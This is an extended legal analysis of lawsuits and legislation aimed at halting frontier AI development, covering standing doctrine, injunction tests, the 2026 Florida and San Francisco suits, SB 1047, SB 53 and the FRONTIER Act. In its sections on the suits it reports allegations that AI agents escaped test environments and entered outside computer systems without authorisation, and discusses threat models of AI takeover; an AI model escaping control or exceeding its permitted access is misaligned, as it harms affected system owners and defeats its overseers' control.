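*Cousart* supports her decision less than the quotation suggests, because the judge in that case was not deciding whether a person could ever have standing to sue over a catastrophe. Law360's *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024) describes a proposed class action against OpenAI and Microsoft over how they had trained their AI. The judge was annoyed that the claimants had filled a very long complaint with warnings about the future of humanity, which made their legal claims hard to find. The lesson for lawyers is that a complaint should describe the client's own injury and omit general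 commentary on AI.

### Massachusetts and the rising sea

Hunt's best precedent was *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts and others challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that American cars produced too small a share of world emissions for regulation to make much difference. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Massachusetts had standing, because the rising sea had already begun to cover land that the state owned and would cover more. Justice Stevens wrote that the risk of catastrophe was real, though remote, and that regulating cars would reduce it to some extent.

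Hunt argued that he too could seek an order against a major contributor to a problem, even if other contributors remained. Judge Otake distinguished the case because Congress had authorised people to challenge the agency's decisions but had given Hunt no comparable right. A claimant with a procedural right to protect a concrete interest does not have to meet the normal standards for how soon the harm will come or how far a ruling would prevent it.

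That is a fair distinction, and she could have added two more. Massachusetts is a state, which the Court thought entitled it to "special solicitude", and it had already lost land. But a partial remedy can be enough without a statute. Suppose that AI developers together create a 10% risk of catastrophe and that OpenAI's research accounts for two fifths of it. Stopping that research might lower the risk to 6%, which would be well worth having, provided its rivals did not expand to take its place.

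Hunt had not asked for an order against development, however. Barring ChatGPT from Hawaii might protect local jobs, but it would leave a worldwide risk at about 10%, because OpenAI could keep building more powerful systems in California. A claimant who fears a worldwide catastrophe needs an order against development, preferably one that covers several companies.

### A danger to everyone

The majority in the surveillance case said that the absence of any other possible claimant "is not a reason to find standing". They regarded the rule as a limit on judges' power and thought some disputes belong to elected politicians, even if those politicians do nothing. Still, it would be strange if someone could sue over a risk to her own house but nobody could sue over a risk to the whole world. Marshall made a similar complaint about *Lyons*.

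Federal law does not rule out standing merely because everyone shares the danger. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court explained that such claims usually fail because the harm is abstract, like a general interest in seeing the law obeyed. A concrete harm can count even if a great many people suffer it, as in a mass poisoning. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), young people sued the federal government over climate change. The Ninth Circuit accepted that water shortages had forced one plaintiff out of her home, and that it did not matter how many others had suffered similar harm. The plaintiffs lost because the court concluded that it had no power to order the sweeping change in national policy they wanted.

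Someone who claims that AI may kill her is therefore alleging a concrete and personal injury, even if it would kill everyone else too. Her case is in one respect easier than that of Lyons, because he could not show that he would be among the victims. Judge Otake did not consider such a claim. Hunt's complaint described experts' warnings about advanced AI, but the harms the judge analysed were to Hawaii's economy, culture and public life.

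The claimant would still have to show that her death was sufficiently likely. For AI to take over, a company must build a system capable of it, the system must have dangerous aims, and the safeguards must fail. A judge could easily compare this chain of events with the five steps in the surveillance case. If the claimant instead fears that a terrorist will use AI to make a weapon, the chain also includes a stranger's decision, and the Supreme Court is reluctant to guess what strangers will do. It made an exception in a 2019 case about the national census, where it accepted that people would react predictably to a question about citizenship.

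Environmental groups have sometimes overcome a low probability through the size of their membership. In a 2006 case about a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted evidence that an EPA rule would give each person a lifetime risk of skin cancer of between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000. That is tiny, but the Natural Resources Defense Council had about 490,000 members, so between two and four of them could expect to get cancer because of the rule. Even at the lower figure, the chance that at least one member would is

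$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{200{,}000}\right)^{490{,}000} \approx 91\%$$

The court held that the group had standing. The method has had weaker legal support since 2009, when the Supreme Court refused to let another environmental group rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member would suffer harm.

Adding up the risk across members would not help with a catastrophe in any case. The calculation works because one member's cancer is largely independent of another's. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, the chance that it will kill at least one of 490,000 members is still only 1%. More members make the feared loss larger but no more likely, and standing depends mainly on likelihood. On standing, federal courts have no equivalent of Justice Ryan's sliding scale, although Stevens's remark about remote catastrophes is a small step towards one.

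### Congress and the state courts

Congress could make these cases easier with a statute that lets private people sue over unsafe AI development, as it has done for several kinds of pollution. Claimants would still need a concrete injury, because under *TransUnion*, Congress cannot create one simply by passing a law. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning organisation, is using a routine case against a small town in Tennessee to argue that such "citizen suits" are unconstitutional. One of the main issues is whether private people or the government should control enforcement of federal law.

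Article III does not bind state courts, as Thomas noted in his *TransUnion* dissent. Each state has its own standing rules, and some are more generous. Hunt relied only on state law, so he could have sued in a Hawaiian court, where his arguments about expertise might have carried more weight. A company from another state can often move such a case to federal court. But if the federal judge then finds that the claimant lacks standing, the case usually goes back to state court, so a defendant gains little by moving it only to raise that objection. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI is among the AI suits filed in state court from the start.

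## The 2026 suits to halt frontier AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist at a given time. In autumn 2026, Florida and a group of nonprofits asked state courts to stop companies from building more capable ones. Florida is seeking a temporary injunction against OpenAI, and the nonprofits are asking a San Francisco judge to freeze development at five companies. As of early December 2026, neither judge is known to have ruled, so most of the claims about the companies are still allegations.

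### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's original complaint, filed on 1 June 2026, was mainly about ChatGPT as people already use it. The Florida Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing the chatbot as safe although it had helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state wants damages and penalties of up to \$10,000 per violation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October, with the same lawyers and long identical passages in their complaints.

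OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court because the complaint mentioned a federal law on children's online privacy. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that Florida asked the court on 10 July to send the case back, arguing that its claims relied only on state law. By late September the case was back in state court in Highlands County, where federal standing rules do not apply.

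On 28 September, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the other orders he wants, which would require OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting young children's data without their parents' consent, and make the chatbot seem less human, for instance by limiting its use of the first person.

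OpenAI can object that the ban on new models has little to do with the June complaint. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect what the claimant might win at trial, and a ban on training an unreleased model would not protect anyone from the existing ChatGPT. Florida relies on its nuisance claim to answer this objection. According to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica report, the state now calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man".

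OpenAI's public reply was mild. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI had also announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the pause came after Florida's filing. But on the day Florida filed the motion, Walker and Lotz already described the announcement as recent, so the motion probably did not cause the pause. Bot Mutiny reports that in mid-November the motion was still pending and OpenAI said the pause would continue.

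Both sides can use the pause in their arguments. OpenAI can argue, as Islington's council did about its trees, that it is already dealing with the danger and an order is unnecessary. Florida can reply that OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough and could resume training before anyone could return to court. An order would also burden the company less while training is paused.

### A lighter test for the state

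A private claimant who wants a temporary injunction in Florida must show that it has a substantial likelihood of winning at trial, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that damages would not be an adequate remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. This test is close to the federal one in *Winter v. NRDC*.

The state has an easier task. Florida appeal courts have held that when a government seeks an injunction to enforce its police power, its general power to protect health and safety, judges presume irreparable harm and disregard alternative remedies. Florida's consumer protection statute also lets the attorney general sue anyone "likely to violate" it. And a judge can excuse the state from putting up security for the defendant's losses, which would otherwise be a serious obstacle when the defendant is worth more than \$850 billion.

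The presumption of irreparable harm does not remove all the difficulty of proving an unlikely catastrophe, because Florida must still show that it will probably win at trial. Courts have applied the presumption in cases such as breaches of local zoning rules, where lawmakers had already decided that the conduct was harmful and the government only had to prove that it was happening. Florida has no rule against training a large model. To win on nuisance, the state must therefore persuade the judge of the point in dispute, that the training is an unreasonable danger to the public.

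### Four nonprofits against five developers

The San Francisco claimants are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

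The plaintiffs are seeking two court orders, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentator's analysis of the 63-page complaint. The first would stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems as of 12 November. The second would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. The companies could keep selling their existing products.

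Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
2. developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

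The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a private claimant can sue over a company's breach of another statute, such as one on computer crime, even if that statute gives her no right to sue. A court can also act against someone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so the law allows orders against future conduct.

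Private claimants cannot recover damages under California's Unfair Competition Law, however. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin* (2003) that they can obtain only an injunction and restitution, meaning the return of money or property that the defendant took from them. Only public officials can seek civil penalties. This limit matters little to the nonprofits, which want an injunction rather than compensation. Because they are not seeking damages, they also avoid the problem that defeated the residents of Jackson Township, who had to put a figure on their extra risk of cancer.

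Some of the five practices are easier to call unlawful than others. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime, although the companies will say that the relevant statutes require that a person acted knowingly, and that no employee told the AI to do it. California has no statute that bans building AGI, so the nonprofits must argue either that this practice is "unfair", which is a vaguer term than "unlawful", or that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

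The nonprofits sued only under the Unfair Competition Law, so nuisance seems to be one of the laws they borrow to support that claim and not a separate claim. This could help them avoid a California rule that normally lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it injures her in a way it does not injure everyone else. A danger to all humanity would not meet that test, and the companies will say that the nonprofits are evading it. On the substance, the nonprofits can point to *ConAgra*, where the lead paint companies' knowledge of the danger helped make them liable, but those companies had promoted a product that was already poisoning children.

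### Standing through diverted resources

California voters narrowed the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, after lawyers had used it to extract settlements from small businesses on behalf of clients who had lost nothing. To sue, a private claimant must now have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. The nonprofits cite as their loss the resources they have diverted to dealing with the companies' conduct.

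The California Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The insurer Aetna had a policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours advising doctors and opposing the policy, and the court held that this time could count as lost property. Money spent on the lawsuit does not count. A federal court would probably be less receptive, because the U.S. Supreme Court warned in the surveillance case that people cannot manufacture standing by spending money.

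The companies' best answer is that the association was reacting to a specific policy that affected its own members, whereas a group such as the Alliance for Secure AI exists to campaign about AI and would presumably have spent its money on that regardless of what these five companies did. Each nonprofit will have a stronger argument if it can identify work it dropped to respond to a particular event.

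### Why the incidents matter

Both sets of claimants rely on reports that AI agents at OpenAI and other developers escaped from test environments or entered outside computer systems without permission. These reports allow them to argue that the loss of control has begun and that only its worst consequences lie in the future. The Illinois judges reasoned in much the same way about the Wilsonville landfill. Without the reported incidents, a judge would have only a forecast to consider, as Judge Otake did when she dismissed Tamlyn Hunt's suit.

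The incidents also provide part of the mechanism that the German constitutional court found missing in the collider complaint. Nobody had observed a black hole causing damage near Geneva, whereas OpenAI acknowledges, according to Hetzscholdt, that its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

But there is a large gap between unauthorised access to a website and the end of civilisation. Walker and Lotz report that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused any real-world harm. In its motion, Florida credited "the grace of the Almighty" that no OpenAI agent has yet damaged a water supply or a power grid. A defence lawyer would say that Florida has conceded that the harm it fears has not happened.

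The incidents also support an order short of the freeze the claimants want. If agents keep escaping test environments, the obvious remedy is to make the companies use more secure ones, report every escape and pay for the damage. A judge could require separate proof of the catastrophic risk before ordering a freeze, just as dust and smells alone would not have closed the landfill.

### The companies' own warnings

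For that proof, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow claimants quote the chief executives of every defendant company except Google, and a paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper describes the arrival of AGI by 2030 as plausible and warns that AGI might cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that things go very badly at 25%. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of "civilization destruction". In Florida, Uthmeier cites Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 and warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

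Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Both states make an exception for a defendant's own statements and those of people authorised to speak for it. The exception applies to each company separately, so Amodei's estimate is not an admission by Google. Some of the quotations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but he had not yet founded OpenAI, which he announced that December. This makes the quotation weaker evidence against the company, but Florida can use it against Altman himself because he is also a defendant there.

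AI executives have as much reason to reassure the public as the collider's physicists did, so a judge should find their alarming estimates more credible. Some interviews could be attempts to advertise a product's power by frightening people, but that explanation does not fit Christiano well, since he is a safety researcher.

A more serious problem is that the estimates have no visible method. Amodei did not say in the quoted remark what counted as going "really, really badly", by when, or how he reached 25%. The 1% estimate in Lliuya's case came with a method the other side could challenge. An honest executive cross-examined about the 25% would probably say it was a guess. As in an endangerment prosecution, the figure would be evidence that Amodei knew of a danger, but not of how great the danger is.

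Anthropic's prospectus may be the most legally useful document. Two days before the nonprofits sued, the company told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. This is excellent evidence that damages would be inadequate, because a claimant normally has to argue that the defendant could not pay, and Anthropic has acknowledged in a formal filing that the harm might be too large for anyone to pay for. The passage is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely, since companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to avoid shareholder lawsuits.

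Florida also uses the warnings to argue that OpenAI can hardly object to an order. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," Uthmeier wrote in the motion, citing an OpenAI essay and an open letter from 1,300 AI employees that both call for enforced slowdowns if necessary. OpenAI can fairly answer that wanting a rule for everyone does not mean consenting to an order against itself alone.

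### Likelihood, gravity, nearness and cost

Nobody disputes that the feared harm is as grave as a harm can be. Both sets of claimants can probably prove that more agents will misbehave, but neither has yet shown that a catastrophe is "highly probable" or close to it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about such suits in September. The claimants' best hope is a judge who adopts Justice Ryan's sliding scale and, as the Eighth Circuit did over Lake Superior, accepts expert concern as enough to act on when nobody can measure the danger.

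California's test for preliminary injunctions is more favourable to the nonprofits than the federal one. Judges weigh the chance of success at trial against the harm that each side would suffer in the meantime, and a stronger showing on one makes up for a weaker showing on the other, though the claimant still needs some real prospect of winning. The nonprofits would also have to put up security, and no charity could cover the losses of five of the largest companies in the world. A permanent injunction after trial needs no security, but the trial could be years away.

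Nearness is harder for Florida, because a temporary injunction covers only the time until trial. Suppose Amodei's 25% referred to a period of ten years and the risk were the same every year. The chance of disaster in the two years before a trial would be

$$1 - 0.75^{2/10} \approx 5.6\%$$

That is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, although few people would board a plane with the same chance of crashing. The two-year figure is lower still if most of the risk comes from later, more capable systems. Florida could reply that the calculation counts the wrong event, because the harm to prevent is the creation of a dangerous model, which could be very near. A company might train such a model before the trial and lose control of it afterwards, and a judge cannot order the deletion of copies that nobody can find.

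The requested orders differ in cost. Florida's would let OpenAI continue if an independent body approved its safeguards, while the nonprofits' would stop five companies from improving their best systems. Florida's June complaint attributed more than a third of the American stock market's value to AI, and much of that value presumably depends on future models. The freeze would still be milder than Judge Lord's order in the Reserve Mining case, which shut a working plant overnight, because the companies could keep selling their existing systems.

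Both orders are also vague. American courts, like Lord Upjohn in the Redland case, insist on precise orders, because a company that disobeys is in contempt. It is unclear who would approve OpenAI's guardrails, and by what standard. It is also unclear whether a model is "more capable" if it writes better code but worse poetry, or gives the same answers at half the price. A limit on the computing power used in training would be much easier to enforce, though companies can also improve a model without using more computing power.

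### Whether a judge should decide this

The defendants' strongest legal argument is probably separation of powers, the principle that legislators make rules and judges apply them. Each state has a precedent that is awkward for the claimants.

In *Diamond v. General Motors* (1971), a Los Angeles resident sued 293 companies and public bodies over the city's smog on behalf of more than seven million people, seeking damages and an injunction against the pollution. Smog was already causing harm, so his evidence was far better than any the nonprofits have about extinction. The California Court of Appeal still dismissed the case, because he was asking a judge to set stricter pollution standards than elected officials had chosen and to enforce them against an entire region's industry. Later California courts have also declined to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of economic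 policy, such as how health insurers should share financial risk with hospitals.

In Florida, Miami-Dade County sued gun makers and asked the court to order them to redesign their weapons. The appeal court rejected the claim in *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), reasoning that judges can't enact regulations through an injunction.

The claimants can distinguish both cases to some extent. California already had detailed air pollution rules when Diamond sued, and officials to enforce them. Florida's legislature had taken control of gun regulation away from the counties, whereas Uthmeier sues for the state itself under statutes that authorise him to do so. A gun maker has lost control of a gun by the time someone fires it, but OpenAI still controls the model it is training. The AI companies would reply that California has a statute on frontier developers, which requires disclosure but does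 not require them to halt development.

*Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) helps the nonprofits on that point. The California Supreme Court held that a claimant can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has expressly permitted, but it distinguished permitting an activity from merely failing to ban it. California has neither banned nor authorised building AGI.

Scholars disagree about whether courts should expand public nuisance actions. Thomas Merrill argued in *Is Public Nuisance a Tort?* (2011) that these actions belong to public law and that courts should not expand them without authority from the legislature. Leslie Kendrick, in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), defended them as a traditional response to dangers that other institutions have failed to deal with. Her argument is strongest if the legislature has no time to act, as the claimants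 believe, but a judge has to accept much of their forecast before relying on it.

Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits have good evidence of safety problems but a much weaker case for the freeze. He objects that they treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it, and notes that nobody can predict how aircraft or medicines will behave with complete certainty either. The comparison partly helps the nonprofits, because a manufacturer can't sell a new airliner or drug until a regulator approves it, and Florida wants something similar for AI models. But it more clearly supports giving that decision to a regulator rather than a judge, who has no engineering staff and hears only the evidence and arguments the two sides present.

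### Free speech and federal law

OpenAI has already raised a free-speech defence under the First Amendment in a separate federal suit, brought by the widow of a man killed in the shooting at Florida State University. She replied that the amendment does not cover the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the Constitution protects much of what AI systems produce, partly because users have a right to receive it. Peter Salib argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), on the grounds that no person chooses the words. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a boy's suicide, the federal judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

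The argument is weaker against a freeze than against Florida's other requests. An order not to train a model that can break into computers restricts the model's capabilities, regardless of the text it produces. Uthmeier's motion would be safer without the request to limit ChatGPT's use of the word "I", which directly restricts its words.

The companies may also argue that federal law overrides the states' claims. Congress has passed no safety rules for building frontier models, so there is little for state law to conflict with. The federal children's privacy statute does override inconsistent state rules, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2022, in a case against Google, that it allows state-law claims over conduct the statute also forbids. The ruling covers only a small part of Florida's motion.

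OpenAI has a stronger objection to where the suit was filed. The company is based in San Francisco, and it will ask why a county judge in Florida should decide what it may build in California for customers worldwide. Florida could more easily get an order against releasing new models in Florida, but this would leave the worldwide danger untouched, as Hunt's proposed ban would have done in Hawaii. The nonprofits avoided this problem by suing in California, where several of the companies are based.

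### Rivals and lost benefits

If a court stops only OpenAI, its competitors will carry on, and they may be less careful. The nonprofits are therefore suing five companies at once. They can't sue every developer in the world, so their freeze would mostly delay development. If the nearest developer outside the case is a year behind, someone will pass the frozen level in about a year. How much that year helps depends on how well governments or safety researchers use it.

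A court order to stop development would avoid the antitrust risk of a voluntary agreement among the companies. Competitors who agree to restrict what they make risk breaking antitrust law, and ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit filed in September over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. A company that stops because a judge ordered it to has made no agreement with anyone.

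The companies will also point to what a freeze would cost everyone else. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose better AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 600,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, the freeze would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

$$\frac{600{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0075\%$$

If the risk of extinction is 10%, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated for the next decade, the freeze would have to remove less than a thousandth of that risk to outweigh the lost benefits. On these figures the lost benefits are a weak objection, and the companies would do better to dispute the 10% estimate or argue that the freeze would not reduce the risk because less careful developers would build the technology instead. A judge has no good way to settle either point from the evidence so far. Before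 deciding, she could order the companies to produce their internal risk assessments, which would burden them little and give the court better evidence than interviews.

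## California's SB 1047: the dispute over enforcement before harm

The nonprofits suing in San Francisco would have a stronger case if California had a law against releasing dangerous AI models. The state legislature passed such a bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack doing \$500 million of damage. Much of the argument over the bill was about what the attorney general could do to a developer that had broken the rules but had not yet hurt anyone.

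### What the amendments removed

Early versions of the bill let the attorney general sue over any violation. A court could fine a developer up to 10% of the model's development cost, and up to 30% for a later violation. It could do so even if the developer had only neglected its paperwork and the model was harmless. A court could also order a model deleted, but only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have told developers what precautions to take.

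In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. It wanted the state to sue before harm occurred only if a developer had failed to produce or follow a safety plan, had lied about the plan, or was creating an imminent risk of catastrophe. Otherwise the developer would face liability after a disaster, and the quality of its plan would help a court decide whether it had taken reasonable care.

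Legislators accepted much of this in August. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), they dropped the proposed Division but gave some of its powers to another state agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors. The largest fines would have applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm or loss of property, or that amounted to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". This wording was stricter than the federal waste statute, which requires only that waste "may present" an endangerment.

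The amendments still allowed enforcement before harm, because the final text listed injunctions separately and did not require harm or imminence for them. Anthropic (2024) complained in a second letter that the attorney general could still enforce the whole bill by injunction before any harm had occurred. It considered this power much narrower than the earlier ones but still "a vector for overreach".

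The attorney general could therefore have asked a court to block a release by showing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however distant. The California Supreme Court's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute about a hazardous-waste site, would have helped. The court held that when a government seeks a preliminary injunction under a law that provides for one, and will probably win at trial, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The bill would have done less for a claimant who wanted to stop training. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required developers to have a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before they began training, but its ban on unreasonable risk would have applied only to using and releasing the model.

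Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he criticised the bill for covering only the largest models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security.

### Can a court stop a model under the later laws?

California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, saying it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. The attorney general can seek up to \$1 million for a violation, but the statute does not ban unreasonably dangerous models or expressly let a court stop one. Someone could try to use California's Unfair Competition Law to get an injunction against a developer that breaks its own published framework. That would stop the release of an unreasonably dangerous model only if the developer,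 which writes the framework, had promised in it not to release one.

New York's RAISE Act at first went further. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, it banned the deployment of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or \$1 billion of damage. The attorney general could seek an injunction or a fine of up to \$10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. The amended version dropped the ban on deployment and cut the maximum first fine to \$1 million. A court may still be able to order a developer to publish or report something, but a developer no longer breaks the Act merely by releasing a dangerous model.

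Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires independent audits. Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that the auditors check whether companies keep their own safety commitments, whereas California and New York rely on the companies' reports. An auditor might find the evidence that a claimant like Tamlyn Hunt lacked. But the requirement does not itself let anyone stop a model, and a company can pass by keeping weak commitments.

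Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, without going to court first. The Commission does not have to wait for an injury, because the Act defines systemic risk to include reasonably foreseeable effects. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider for refusing, by up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so this power may come too late if a model escapes during testing.

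### The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act

Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to give the federal government this kind of power too, by letting it block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. But on 16 October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and the draft would make the power hard to use.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten either more than \$1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that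 the 37-page draft bill never mentions Anthropic, but the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since defended it as Anthropic's work.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee. The two proposals set similar thresholds for the size of the harm but differ on who can stop a model.

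| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| How long the first order lasts | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| What the judge decides | Whether a final order was unreasonable or unlawful | Every question, "without deference" to Commerce |
| State laws of general application | Preserved | State courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

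The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary issue an order based on a preliminary determination, without warning the developer if there is no time. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. Courts cannot review this first order until the Secretary replaces it with a final one, unless the developer argues that the law is unconstitutional. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. If a developer disobeys, a court must enforce the order without asking whether the harm would be irreparable or damages would be adequate, which are two of the four factors in the *eBay* test.

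The House bill also has a helpful definition of imminence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an imminent catastrophic risk is "present or impending", so the risk must be near but the deaths can come later. The U.S. Supreme Court read the waste statute the same way in the KFC case. If a company were about to release a model that could help terrorists build a weapon, the Secretary could step in without predicting when they would use the weapon.

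Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collects objections to the company's draft. The draft would require a judge to consider how an order would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that it did not also tell the judge to consider the harm of not issuing one. Most judges would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the request, but the one-sided wording could matter in a close case. Calvin also thought the draft would make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting frontier development. It would threaten the pending Florida and San Francisco requests, for example.

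Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's comparison with urgent workplace and chemical hazards, where courts can act quickly. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing the case, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. But he also takes the potential for abuse seriously, since under the House bill an administration with a grudge against a company could shut down its best model for weeks before a judge considered the evidence.

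Workplace safety law suggests a good compromise. Like Anthropic's draft, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government to ask a court to stop an imminent danger, but it also lets a judge issue a short order without first notifying the employer. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement could remove it. This definition would suit the villagers below the dam, because it depends on whether a disaster could happen before a remedy takes effect.

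Cimino has promised to rewrite the parts about state law and said they should leave states a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Some members of Congress want broader powers. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow their models. Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

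### Why not wait for the harm?

Anthropic's 2024 argument for relying on liability was reasonable. Nobody knew which precautions worked, and a regulator who guessed wrong could have forced every developer to adopt useless ones. Developers usually know more about their own models than officials do, and the risk of having to pay for a disaster gives them a reason to use that knowledge. After an accident, a court can also examine what went wrong instead of predicting what might.

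The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought liability makes better use of private parties' superior knowledge and costs less to administer. Regulation works better when injurers can't pay for all the harm they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit. An AI catastrophe could involve both problems, since a company might be unable to pay and the victims might be unable to prove which model was responsible.

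Shavell developed the first problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court awards. Suppose a company worth \$10 billion has a 1% chance of causing \$1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

$$1\% \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$10\text{ billion}$$

But like the owner of the chemical tank, the company can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only

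$$1\% \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$0.1\text{ billion}$$

A \$1 billion precaution that halved the risk would prevent \$5 billion of expected harm but save the company only \$50 million.

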